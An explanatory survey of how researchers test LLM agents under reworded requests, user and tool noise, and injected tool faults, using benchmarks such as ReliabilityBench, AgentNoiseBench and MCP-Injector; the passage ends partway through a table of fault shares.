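# Reliability of LLM agents under injected faults and perturbations, and how the user's context changes it

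## What an agent is and what it means to test it under stress

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a flight search or a payment service. Researchers usually measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known right outcomes. These tests usually run in an environment where every tool works and every request is clear. In real use, people phrase the same request in different ways, services time out, and websites change their layout. Testing an agent under stress means introducing such disturbances on purpose and counting how many tasks it still completes.

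### One booking, step by step

In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), agents had to find and book the cheapest flight, using four tools that search flights, hold a seat, confirm the booking and look up the itinerary. Suppose a traveller named Ana types, "Book me the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Friday."

The harness, the program that runs the loop around the model, sends the model her sentence and a description of the four tools. The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and fills in the cities and the date. The model can't search for anything itself, so the harness runs the search and adds the result (three flights, at €84, €97 and €120) to the text the model gets next. The model then calls the hold tool for the €84 flight, calls the confirmation tool, and writes to Ana that she has a ticket. This message contains no tool call,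 so the loop stops.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, also uses the word "scaffold" for the harness, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. This matters under stress. If the harness automatically retries a timed-out search, the timeout never reaches the model, and a reader of the score may credit the model with robustness that comes from the harness's code.

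The agent's message to Ana is poor evidence that the booking succeeded, since a model can write "booked" whether or not a booking exists. Gupta defines a task as a description in words, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier, which is a function that compares the starting state with the final one and returns 1 or 0. For flights, the verifier checks the reservation records for the status "confirmed" and the right passenger name. This end-state check deliberately ignores the steps the agent took, so an agent that searched twice and took unnecessary steps still passes. The check can also misjudge a result. Anthropic describes a flight task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the solution the test's designers had in mind.

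A disturbance can occur at several points in Ana's booking. She might word the request differently or change her mind halfway through. The search tool might time out or return old prices. If the agent works through the airline's website, a banner might cover the button it needs. If one agent searches and a second pays, the message between them might lose a line. The harness might also have stored outdated notes on Ana from earlier sessions, such as the name on a passport she has since replaced.

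### Perturbations, faults and attacks

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the request or the environment that leaves the task solvable and its correct outcome unchanged. If Ana writes the date instead of "Friday", the correct ticket is still the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds. The request might say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a tool's reply might have reordered fields or a new date format.

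A fault is a deliberate malfunction in something the agent depends on, such as a timeout, an error code or wrong data. Many faults are obvious, but a silent fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong, stale or incomplete, with no error message. Suppose a flight search omits some results and returns only the flights at €97 and €120. The reply doesn't show that anything is missing, so the agent books the €97 flight and reports success, and the log of the run shows no error.

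A fault can make an agent's run fail without any immediate signal that something is wrong. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages that cooperating agents send one another, over more than 29,000 runs. Among the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% where the fault had removed part of a message's content. These are shares of failures that followed an injected fault, so they don't measure how often messages lose content in ordinary use.

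*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the stricter vocabulary that engineers of dependable computers use. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is service that deviates from correct service. In Ana's case, the dropped line is the fault, the €97 recorded in the agent's log as the lowest price is the error, and the wrong ticket is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure. If the search had dropped the €120 flight instead, Ana would still have flown for €84. The paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is close to the opposite of a silent fault in an agent's tools. Its nearest term for Ana's wrong ticket is "unsignaled failure".

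Perturbations and faults overlap more than their definitions suggest. Rabanser and colleagues count a renamed tool parameter as a harmless change of environment, while Gupta lists "schema drift", a mismatch in data format after a version change, among the faults. Much the same test can therefore count as a perturbation in one study and a fault in another. The distinction still matters in practice because a fault can make the task impossible. Gupta's list includes a hard rate limit, such as a suspended account, that no retry can get past. The best an agent can then do for Ana is tell her plainly that it could not book, but a check that looks only for a confirmed reservation would score that response zero.

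Attacks differ from randomly injected faults in how the disturbance is chosen. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious from nonmalicious faults by the objective of the person behind them, though a rival airline that hides a competitor's fares and a broken cache can produce the same shortened list. An experimenter draws faults from a stated mix of types and probabilities, whereas an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage and tries again when it fails. An agent that survives 90% of random truncations might fail on every one that an attacker picks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure only natural variation and incidental faults, not adversarial attacks.

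### Three older practices

Engineers injected faults into computers long before language models existed, and *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys their methods. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation, which flipped bits at random places in the chip. They used the other processor as a reference to identify which bits had changed. Cheaper methods used software to overwrite memory or registers. The survey describes a typical set-up as an injector, a library of faults, a workload that keeps the system busy, and a monitor. An agent experiment has much the same parts, with benchmark tasks as the workload and the log of tool calls as the monitor's record. The survey also notes a limit that applies equally to agents, which is that injection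 reveals how a system responds to emulated faults but can't provide the mean time between failures. An experimenter who makes Ana's search time out can see what the agent does next, but can't infer from that how many searches will time out next month.

Chaos engineering moved the practice from single machines to large online services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix ran Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen virtual machines behind its service during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. This grew into a general method: choose a measure of normal service that reflects what users experience, predict that it will hold steady, cause a failure for an experimental group of users but not for a control group, and look for a difference. Netflix's measure was the number of video streams started each second. In the paper's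 worked example, the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching is disabled, on the hypothesis that people will start just as many videos without it. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, 2019) reports a later Netflix platform that generates and runs such experiments automatically. Gupta applies the idea to agents, but in a simulated system instead of a live one. A wrong booking has no real consequences in a simulation, though Basiri and colleagues would object that no test environment reproduces everything about production. Netflix could make a service fail for chosen users only, but its engineers used this ability to keep experiments small and to form the two groups, not to ask whom a failure hurts most.

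Metamorphic testing addresses another difficulty, which is that testers often don't know the right output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, take a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A deliberately faulty version returns a distance of 34 from c to a, which a tester can't practically check in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34. The tester runs the reversed query, gets a different distance, and so finds the bug. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) formally defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property that ties a sequence of inputs to their outputs, and testers build "follow-up" cases from existing "source" cases. Because the property is necessary, a violation proves that something is wrong, but agreement proves little, since both answers may be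 wrong in the same way. Gupta's adaptation pairs two wordings of a request that should lead to an equivalent final state, whatever tool calls the agent makes along the way. His benchmark already has a verifier to check outcomes, and the relation adds new requests whose right outcome the tester already knows.

### Why one clean run says little

Unlike the route-finding program, an agent generally doesn't give the same output each time for the same input, because a language model usually draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution. Ana's unchanged request can lead to one series of tool calls on Monday and another on Tuesday. If the booking works with her original wording and fails with a new one, one run of each isn't enough to tell whether the failure was due to the wording or to chance.

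*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of succeeding in both of two runs and a 0.9^8 ≈ 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight. If Ana books one flight a week through this agent for eight weeks, she is more likely than not to have at least one booking go wrong.

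Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is nearly 100%. Anthropic recommends pass@k when one success is enough, such as when a programmer can try several proposed solutions and keep the one that works. It recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers. Pass^k is the better measure for an agent that books flights, because the agent may already have paid for the wrong ticket in a failed attempt.

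The formula 0.9^k applies to a single task with a fixed 90% success rate, not to a benchmark average. Two agents can both score 90% on a single pass through 100 tasks, one because it has a 90% chance on every task and the other because it always succeeds on 90 and always fails on the remaining 10. Over eight runs, the first agent has a pass^k of 43% and the second still has 90%. Rabanser and colleagues criticize average success rates in general because they can't distinguish an agent that fails on known tasks from one that fails at random. Real agents lie somewhere in between. Yao and colleagues measured GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at about 61% on one run and about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been only about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

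Gupta asks what share of bookings would succeed over 1,000 runs with varied phrasings and occasional tool failures. Measuring pass^k in a clean environment tests only the effect of repetition, because the wording stays fixed and the tools keep working.

### Three meanings of user context

The phrase "user context" covers three things in this literature, and a result about one of them rarely carries over to another.

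Sometimes the user's context means how they word a request. Ana can ask for "the cheapest flight" or "whatever costs least" and want the same thing, so the change in wording is a perturbation in the sense above.

The user's context also includes what kind of person is asking. An impatient traveller leaves out the date and gets annoyed when the agent asks for it, while a cautious one wants every step explained. To test this, researchers give different characters to a user simulator, a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, the benchmark τ-trait extends τ-bench in this way, with 218 tasks across retail, airline, telecom and telehealth services. Besides the wording of requests, the user's character affects what information the agent gets, in what order, and how many turns it has before the customer loses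 patience.

The remaining meaning is what the agent has stored about the person: memories, learned skills, tool settings, permissions and policies, together called user-conditioned state. Suppose that Ana's settings require her approval before any payment, while another traveller, Ben, has given his agent standing permission to pay. Both agents get the shortened list without the €84 flight. Ana sees €97, remembers a lower price from the day before and says no. Ben's agent pays and saves a note that €97 is the going rate, which may mislead it next time. In this hypothetical case, the same fault hurts Ben more than Ana, although the two may have typed the same request in the same tone. Older work by Avižienis and colleagues covers a similar case, calling a failure "inconsistent" when some users perceive the incorrect service differently from others, or perceive correct service.

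Customer records in a benchmark don't count as stored state in this sense. The retail part of τ-bench has a database of 500 users, but these are the shop's records, which the agent looks up with a tool. They contain nothing the agent has learned about a customer in earlier conversations.

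## Rewording the request and adding noise to it

Rewording Ana's request is the easiest disturbance to inject, because the experimenter only has to edit a sentence. Making sure that the edited sentence is still a request for the same flight is harder. If it isn't, a failure recorded by the benchmark reflects the experimenter's mistake and isn't evidence that the agent is fragile.

### One request in several wordings

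In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta writes his metamorphic relation for agents, which he calls an action metamorphic relation, as a pair (φ, ψ). The first part, φ, is a function that turns one task description into another. The second, ψ, is the relation the tester expects between the final states after the two requests. In most cases ψ is the identity, meaning that the outcome should not change:

v(S_f, S_0) = v(S′_f, S_0)

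Here v is the verifier, S_0 is the starting state, and S_f and S′_f are the states the agent leaves behind after the original and the altered request. Other choices of ψ are possible, so if φ moved a meeting from 09:00 to 10:00, ψ would move the calendar entry an hour later. The equation also holds when the agent fails both times, but Gupta avoids this problem by counting successes under each condition rather than agreements between pairs.

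One of Gupta's scheduling tasks is "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 09:00." The calendar starts empty and should end with one entry, "Review", at that date and time. The table applies five of his types of change to this request. The altered wordings and the risks are illustrations, not taken from his paper.

| Type of change | Altered request | How such a change can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
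| Synonym | "Schedule a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 09:00." | Swapping "Review" for "Evaluation" would change the calendar entry itself. |
| Reordering | "On 2026-01-01 at 09:00, book a meeting about 'Review'." | With two meetings in one request, a date may attach to the wrong one. |
| Distractor | "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 09:00. Maria lands at 08:30 that day." | A careful agent might ask whether 09:00 is too early. |
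| Mid-task correction | "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 10:00. Sorry, 09:00." | An agent that has already booked 10:00 must also cancel it. |
| Date format | "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 01/01/2026 at 9 a.m." | This date is safe, but 02/01/2026 is 2 January in London and 1 February in New York. |

Gupta's list also includes switching between active and passive voice, splitting or merging instructions, having a language model rephrase the request freely, and replacing exact dates with relative ones. Changing a meeting's date from "1 January 2026" to "tomorrow" keeps the request the same only if the agent knows that today is 31 December 2025.

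### The epsilon scale and Gupta's result

Gupta expresses the intensity of these changes as a number, ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1. Each type of change has a weight, and ε is the sum of the weights of the types applied:

ε = Σ wᵢ · 1[type i applied]

The bracketed term is 1 if the experimenter used that type and 0 otherwise. In practice, Gupta uses only a few fixed levels and doesn't list the weights. He also describes the levels in two different ways. In his definitions, 0.1 means synonyms only, 0.2 adds reordering and distractors, and 0.3 adds paraphrases and corrections. In his experiments, 0.1 already includes reordering and new date formats, and 0.2 adds distractors, corrections and paraphrases. So ε = 0.2 is best read as a label for a set of changes. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the words changed, or that the disturbance was twice as large as at 0.1.

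The experiment tested two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran as both a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and a Reflexion agent, which adds a written self-critique after a failure. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.2, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

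Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, so the whole effect is 14 additional failures. The 160 runs come from 20 tasks, two designs, two repetitions and two fault settings, which means that half of them also had tool faults injected. (A chart caption in the paper gives 96.88% as the fault-free rate, but that doesn't fit the number of runs.)

Both models are now old, and later studies disagree about how much rewording matters. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 199 single-turn requests. Typos and paraphrases in the request and the tools' descriptions lowered each model's accuracy by less than 5 points on average. The margin of error was about 7 points either way, so no single model's drop is clearly different from zero.

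Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, found far larger drops in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where an agent opens drawers and moves objects. They wrote 6,554 paraphrases of 226 goals, using 29 types of paraphrase. Models of up to 24 billion parameters lost between 21% and 52% of their original success rate, and the success rate of one 7-billion-parameter agent trained for these tasks fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Most of the loss came from new names for objects, such as changing "put a book in sidetable" to "put a novel in the end table".

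The disagreement probably comes largely from which words the experimenters allowed to change. Zhou and colleagues told their paraphrasing model to leave locations, names, numbers, dates and "specific entities" alone, which rules out many of the substitutions that did the most damage in ALFWorld. The settings also differ. An ALFWorld agent has to carry the unfamiliar name through many steps, and several of the agents had trained only on ALFWorld's fixed sentence templates.

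A single scale like ε, which adds different types of perturbation together, may lose important information about agents. Kim and colleagues' trained agents did about as well as before when a paraphrase added a word to an object's name, but their performance collapsed when it replaced the name. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different types of perturbation act largely as equivalent noise, but it studied language models outside agent tasks.

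### AgentNoiseBench: noise from users and from tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models, up to GPT-5.2, in *AgentNoiseBench*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. To decide what to inject, they labelled problems by hand in large logs of conversations between users and agents, then counted them. They kept the kinds of noise that were both common and harmful, and sorted them into user-noise and tool-noise.

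Their worked example is an airline customer who asks exactly how many suitcases her reservation allows. The five kinds of user-noise change her message as follows:

- An ambiguous instruction leaves out the reservation.
- An inconsistent one adds that she thinks the answer is either one or three.
- A redundant one asks the same question again.
- Topic drift brings in airline meals and aisle seats.
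- Boundary probing asks whether the airline would tolerate one suitcase too many.

Tool-noise changes the reservation record, which should show an economy ticket with one suitcase. The tool may fail with a "service unavailable" error, leave out fields, or return false facts (first class, three suitcases). It may also add a misleading note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags, or surround the answer with irrelevant technical data.

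A language model writes the noise. The researchers leave the model itself unchanged and search for the instructions, θ, that make its noise most damaging to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3:

θ* = argmax L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is a message from the user or a tool, G is the noise generator, A_ref is the reference agent, and L_deg measures how much worse that agent does. The condition on the right requires that the task remain solvable. Once the researchers have the best instructions, they freeze them and apply them to every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the noise is a deliberately difficult version of what appears in the logs, chosen more as an attacker would choose it than at random. The measured drops therefore probably overstate how much the same kinds of noise reduce performance in ordinary use.

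The team added this noise to existing benchmarks. The airline and retail tasks came from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the delivery and in-store service tasks came from VitaBench. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require combining facts from several documents. They involve no user, so the team added only tool-noise to them. The team sampled a quarter of the tasks in each τ²-Bench and VitaBench scenario, plus 500 search questions, and ran each task four times. By its own count, it tested 24 models, some with step-by-step reasoning both on and off.

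Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, with losses of 21.2% on τ²-Bench, 24.1% on VitaBench and 16.8% on the search questions. They don't explain how they calculated the averages. The table below gives simple means over the 25 rows of their main results, with GPT-5.2 for comparison.

| Success rate | All rows, clean | User-noise | Tool-noise | GPT-5.2, clean | User-noise | Tool-noise |
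|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 64% | 56% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
| Search questions | 36% | – | 29% | 49% | – | 37% |

They conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool-noise than to user-noise. They say this is because a model can often repair a badly worded request from its general knowledge of language, but can't deduce a missing reservation record. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from τ²-Bench. On VitaBench, the averages for the two kinds of noise are less than 2 points apart, and user-noise did at least as much damage as tool-noise in 11 of the 25 rows.

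The paper notes that the difference may arise because the user simulator varies on its own and is hard to control. A simulated customer who is supposed to be vague might give a clear answer as soon as the agent asks, which would weaken the noise. There is also no common unit of severity for vague sentences and failed database lookups, so a comparison between the two kinds of noise partly reflects how much of each the researchers injected. Because every simulated customer gets noise from the same generator, the results don't show whether the noise harms some kinds of users more than others.

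The results for individual noise types deserve less trust than the averages. In the delivery scenario, o3's success rate rises from 39% to 55% with topic drift and to 56% with redundant information. But o3's clean score for delivery is 39.0% in the user-noise table and 53.7% in the tool-noise table. That difference could account for most of the apparent gain, though repeating a question might really help. In the airline scenario, boundary probing leaves the scores of all 16 listed models unchanged to the decimal, which is hard to reconcile with four random runs per task. Wang and colleagues describe contradictions as the worst user-noise and ambiguity as fairly mild, yet in the retail scenario ambiguity lowered every listed model's score more than contradictions did.

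For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the beginning or end, perhaps because by then the agent treats new information as reliable and acts on it. The paper also reports that models with step-by-step reasoning are less robust in most scenarios. In its main table, however, the reasoning models kept a slightly larger share of their noise-free success rate on τ²-Bench and VitaBench under both kinds of noise, and a smaller share only on the search questions.

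### Checking that it is still the same task

A few badly altered requests can produce a large apparent drop in success. If a share q of the requests no longer ask for the original outcome, and the agent always fails on those but succeeds at its clean rate p on the rest, measured success is (1 − q)p. The drop is then qp, even though rewording has done the agent no harm. In Gupta's experiment, p was 96.9% for Gemini, so a q of 9%, or about two tasks out of 20, would produce the entire drop of 8.8 points. A couple of unlucky synonyms or dates could alter that many tasks, and Gupta reports no check that the altered tasks stayed equivalent. His result could therefore reflect real fragility, faulty test cases, or both.

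AgentNoiseBench requires tasks to be solvable, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how they tested this or report an audit of a sample. Some tasks may be unsolvable. In their suitcase example, the tool reports three suitcases instead of one, and the agent can find the right answer only if a second call or another tool returns the true record. Unsolvable tasks would inflate the drop from tool-noise in particular.

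Other researchers filter their paraphrases. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a model is instructed to preserve every constraint, number and name when it writes paraphrases, and a strict equivalence check then discards any whose meaning has changed. In *Brittlebench*, a study of ordinary question answering, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. A model judged 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and three experts labelled 35 more for the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

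Zhou and colleagues audited AgentRobustBench in a similar way. A judge model scored about 50 pairs of each type from 1 (the intent is broken) to 5 (identical), and no pair scored 2 or lower. That cutoff is lenient, because a 3 means that a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous. One pair with a 3 had typos in the names of a patient and a doctor ("Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith"), although the instructions had forbidden changes to proper nouns. Such typos are enough to make an agent fail when it must book an appointment under the right name. The sample is also too small to rule out that up to about 6% of paraphrases are broken. If 6% of requests were broken, a model with 70% clean accuracy would lose about 4 points, close to the largest average drop from typos and paraphrases in the study.

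Romanou and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that paraphrases written by a language model may make a question easier, because they standardize its language or because models do better on text that models wrote. In their tests, paraphrasing by GPT-4o lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Typos and other word-level changes lowered the scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. A benchmark built only from polished paraphrases might therefore miss the failures that hurried human typing causes.

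It helps to report results under several filters, from loose to strict, for whether a paraphrase keeps the original task. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists ways a paraphrase can change the task, such as asking for a list instead of one item, or for "a generic OS" instead of Windows. Its plan specifies three analyses in advance: all retained pairs, pairs that score at least 4 out of 5, and pairs that score 5. If an agent's performance drops less under a stricter filter, changed tasks may have caused some of the original drop. But the drop could also shrink because a strict filter removes legitimate rewordings that are harder, such as an unusual name for a familiar object.

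Kim and colleagues tested this possibility more directly. They gave each model the complete list of object labels in ALFWorld and asked which one a synonym referred to. The trained 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing, but typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that used those synonyms. Even if every synonym they failed to match was a bad one, bad synonyms would explain only a small part of the drop in success. When the target was in view, trained agents picked it up over 90% of the time under its original name but only 20% to 56% of the time under a synonym. This is the best evidence among these studies that rewording alone can make an agent fail. Some of the other paraphrases in the benchmark are less convincing. For example, "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" is supposed to mean that the agent should put it there,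 but an agent could reasonably treat it as a question and answer "no".

Scoring can produce a false drop even when the paraphrase preserves the request's meaning. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found losses of 13–19% when they reworded requests or changed the set of tools, and many of the errors were mismatched parameter values. If one wording leads an agent to enter "NYC" and another "New York", a test that compares text marks one of them wrong. An end-state check would accept both if the tool does.

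*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests ambiguous requests separately from ordinary rewordings. The ambiguous requests are designed to fit two available steps without specifying which, so the correct response is to do nothing and ask, and any booking counts as an unrequested action. For the rewordings, a model other than the agent wrote three versions of each of 108 templates. These made no measurable difference to the plain agent but lowered the scores of versions with a gate, a component that matches each request to a step and can block it. Nearly all of the mismatches came from one family of rewrites, in which "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition" and the matcher chose a neighbouring equipment step.

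## Injecting faults between an agent and its tools

A tool can fail on any call Ana's agent makes, even after the agent has held a seat or paid, whereas a reworded request reaches the agent only once, at the start. Researchers reproduce tool failures on demand with an injector, which is software that intercepts the traffic between the agent and something it depends on and sometimes replaces the reply.

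### Where the injector sits

The simplest place for an injector is around the tool function. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) wraps tool calls in LangChain, a popular library for building agents. The wrapper can raise an error, wait, never return, or call the real tool and change its answer, all without changes to the agent or the tools. But the wrapper sits above the network code, so it doesn't test anything underneath, such as a client library that reconnects by itself. A wrapper written for one agent library may also need changes to work with another.

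Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, moved the injector to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their program, MCP-Injector, acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real tool server, so it works with any agent that uses MCP, whatever library the agent is built with. When it injected no faults, it added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call and made no significant difference to the scores. It can't disturb the language model or any tools that the agent reaches without MCP.

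AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, injects faults into the model's replies. Most agents get these replies over the internet from a model provider, and AgentChaos changes them as they arrive. It can imitate an overloaded provider, a reply that stops halfway, or a safety filter that returns nothing. It can also alter the model's tool call so that a working tool receives the wrong request, but it can't make an airline's search tool return an old price. In the project's sample log, an injected server error reaches the agent as a model reply containing the words "HTTP 500". A real server error would come with an error status, which often prompts client libraries to retry the request automatically, so this kind of injection may bypass the code that normally handles such errors.

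Some benchmarks inject faults at several points. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a separate project despite its name. It injects faults into tool calls, model calls, messages between agents, and guardrails (the checks that block forbidden actions). For agents that use a browser, researchers can also put a network proxy between the browser and the website.

The designer of an injector also has to decide whether the real tool runs. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta) returns a timeout without calling the tool, so if Ana's payment times out, the agent can safely try again. A real timeout might arrive after the airline has taken her money, and a second attempt would then buy a second ticket. To imitate that case, the injector would have to let the payment go through and hide the confirmation. The corruption fault in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) has a similar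 effect, because it changes only the value the agent gets back and leaves the system as a successful call would have left it.

### The injection algorithm

A fault profile tells the injector what to do. Lewandowska, in *Beyond Success Rate*, writes it as (F, λ, δ), where F is the set of fault types, λ gives the probability of each type once a fault occurs, and δ is the chance of a fault on any one call. Combined with Gupta's procedure, the algorithm for each tool call is:

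1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. If u is at least δ, call the tool and pass its result to the agent unchanged.
3. If u is below δ, select a fault type from F using the probabilities in λ.
4. If the selected fault is an error, return an error message without calling the tool.
5. If the selected fault alters data, call the tool, change its result and return the changed version.

Gupta labels his medium profile 0.2 but sets its fault rate, δ, to 17.5%. When a fault occurs, it is a timeout 25% of the time, a rate limit 25%, a partial response 20%, a schema change 15% and stale data 15%. Each call therefore has about a 4.4% chance of timing out and a 2.6% chance of returning stale data. He also defines a light profile with a 7.5% fault rate and a heavy one with 27.5%, but tested only the medium one. The profiles also differ in their mix of faults. For example, only the heavy one includes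 hard rate limits. A drop in success between light and heavy would therefore not show whether more faults or worse faults caused it.

Small fault rates add up over a task. Suppose each call has a 20% chance of a fault and Ana's booking takes five calls. The chance that all five work is 0.8^5 ≈ 33%, so the agent encounters at least one fault 67% of the time. If the faults are brief and independent, and the harness retries each failed call once, a call fails only when both attempts do, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The chance that at least one of the five calls fails is then about 18%.

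A retry helps only if the fault has cleared by the time the harness tries again, so it does nothing against permanent faults. If half of all faults are still present at the retry, the failure rate per call is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the chance of at least one failed call in five rises to 41%.

The agent can also encounter faults at a different rate from the one in the profile. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* attached two of its faults, a missing tool and a schema change, to tools that each task was supposed to need. These faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials because the agent didn't always call the chosen tool. An average over all trials would make such faults look milder than they are.

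### Type, visibility and duration

How an agent can respond to a fault depends on what goes wrong, whether the agent gets an error message, and how long the problem lasts. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Type | In Ana's flight search | Explicit or silent | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply arrives within the time limit. | Explicit | Short, unless the server is down |
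| Rate limit | The airline refuses with a "too many requests" error. | Explicit | Short, unless the airline has suspended the account |
| Partial data | The list omits the €84 flight. | Silent if the list is well-formed | Varies |
| Schema change | The field "price" is now called "fare". | Explicit if the harness rejects the reply, otherwise silent | Until a developer updates the connection |
| Stale data | The list shows yesterday's prices. | Silent | Until the stored copy refreshes |

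Iannillo and colleagues classify faults by duration. A transient fault goes away on its own, a permanent fault recurs on every call until someone fixes it, and an intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts.

Gupta's algorithm treats a fault's visibility and duration as one property, although they are separate. It returns an error message for every recoverable fault and an altered result for every unrecoverable one. A hard rate limit counts as unrecoverable, so the algorithm as printed would run a suspended customer's search and then alter the result, when the airline should return no result.

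Gupta compared fault types by injecting only timeouts, only rate limits, only partial responses, or a mixture. Each condition had 80 runs, from 20 tasks, two agent designs and two repetitions. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts (98.75%), 78 with partial responses (97.5%), 77 with the mixture (96.25%) and 75 with rate limits (93.75%). Gupta concludes that rate limits reduce success the most, and suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt, since agents succeeded more often with the mixture than with rate limits alone.

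The numbers are too small to support either conclusion. Rate limits and the mixture differ by two runs. Even the largest gap, between 75 and 79 successes, would arise by chance about one time in five if the two fault types were equally harmful. The mixture's score also needs no special explanation, because it almost exactly matches the 96.7% average of the three single-type conditions.

The visibility of a fault makes a much larger difference. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations ten times each on twelve fault types. Agents passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool worked but returned poor-quality data.

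Iannillo found a similar pattern in his ChaosLLM experiment, which also separated slightly wrong results from obviously wrong ones. He gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and ran each model on each task three times under each fault, for a total of 45 runs per fault. Every fault lasted the whole run.

| Fault | Correct | Wrong, no warning | Timed out | Error message |
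|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously wrong result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

A calculator that was slightly wrong misled the agents more than three times as often as one that returned nonsense. Iannillo suggests that agents noticed the nonsense, ignored the tool and did the sum themselves. They could do this only because the tasks were so easy. When a tool was set to hang forever, agents answered correctly only in runs where they never called it. Ana's agent can't work out tomorrow's fares without a tool, so obvious faults would probably do more harm in most real work than they did in these tests.

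### A fault mix taken from bug reports

The choice of faults in a profile strongly affects the result, and most researchers choose them by hand. Rabanser and colleagues use 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network failures, leaving only 10% for incomplete, malformed or empty replies. Iannillo and colleagues tried to base the mix on evidence. They collected bug reports and other discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and filtered them down to 57,240 threads. GPT-4o then labelled the type and duration of each failure. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for type and 0.80 for duration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

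Most threads didn't describe a failure. The 13,824 that did, and that had clear labels, gave the probabilities for the profile. If 9,075 of them described a permanent explicit error, the injector selects that fault with probability 9,075/13,824 ≈ 65.6%. Adding up the durations gives these shares for the six types:

| Type | What MCP-Injector does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
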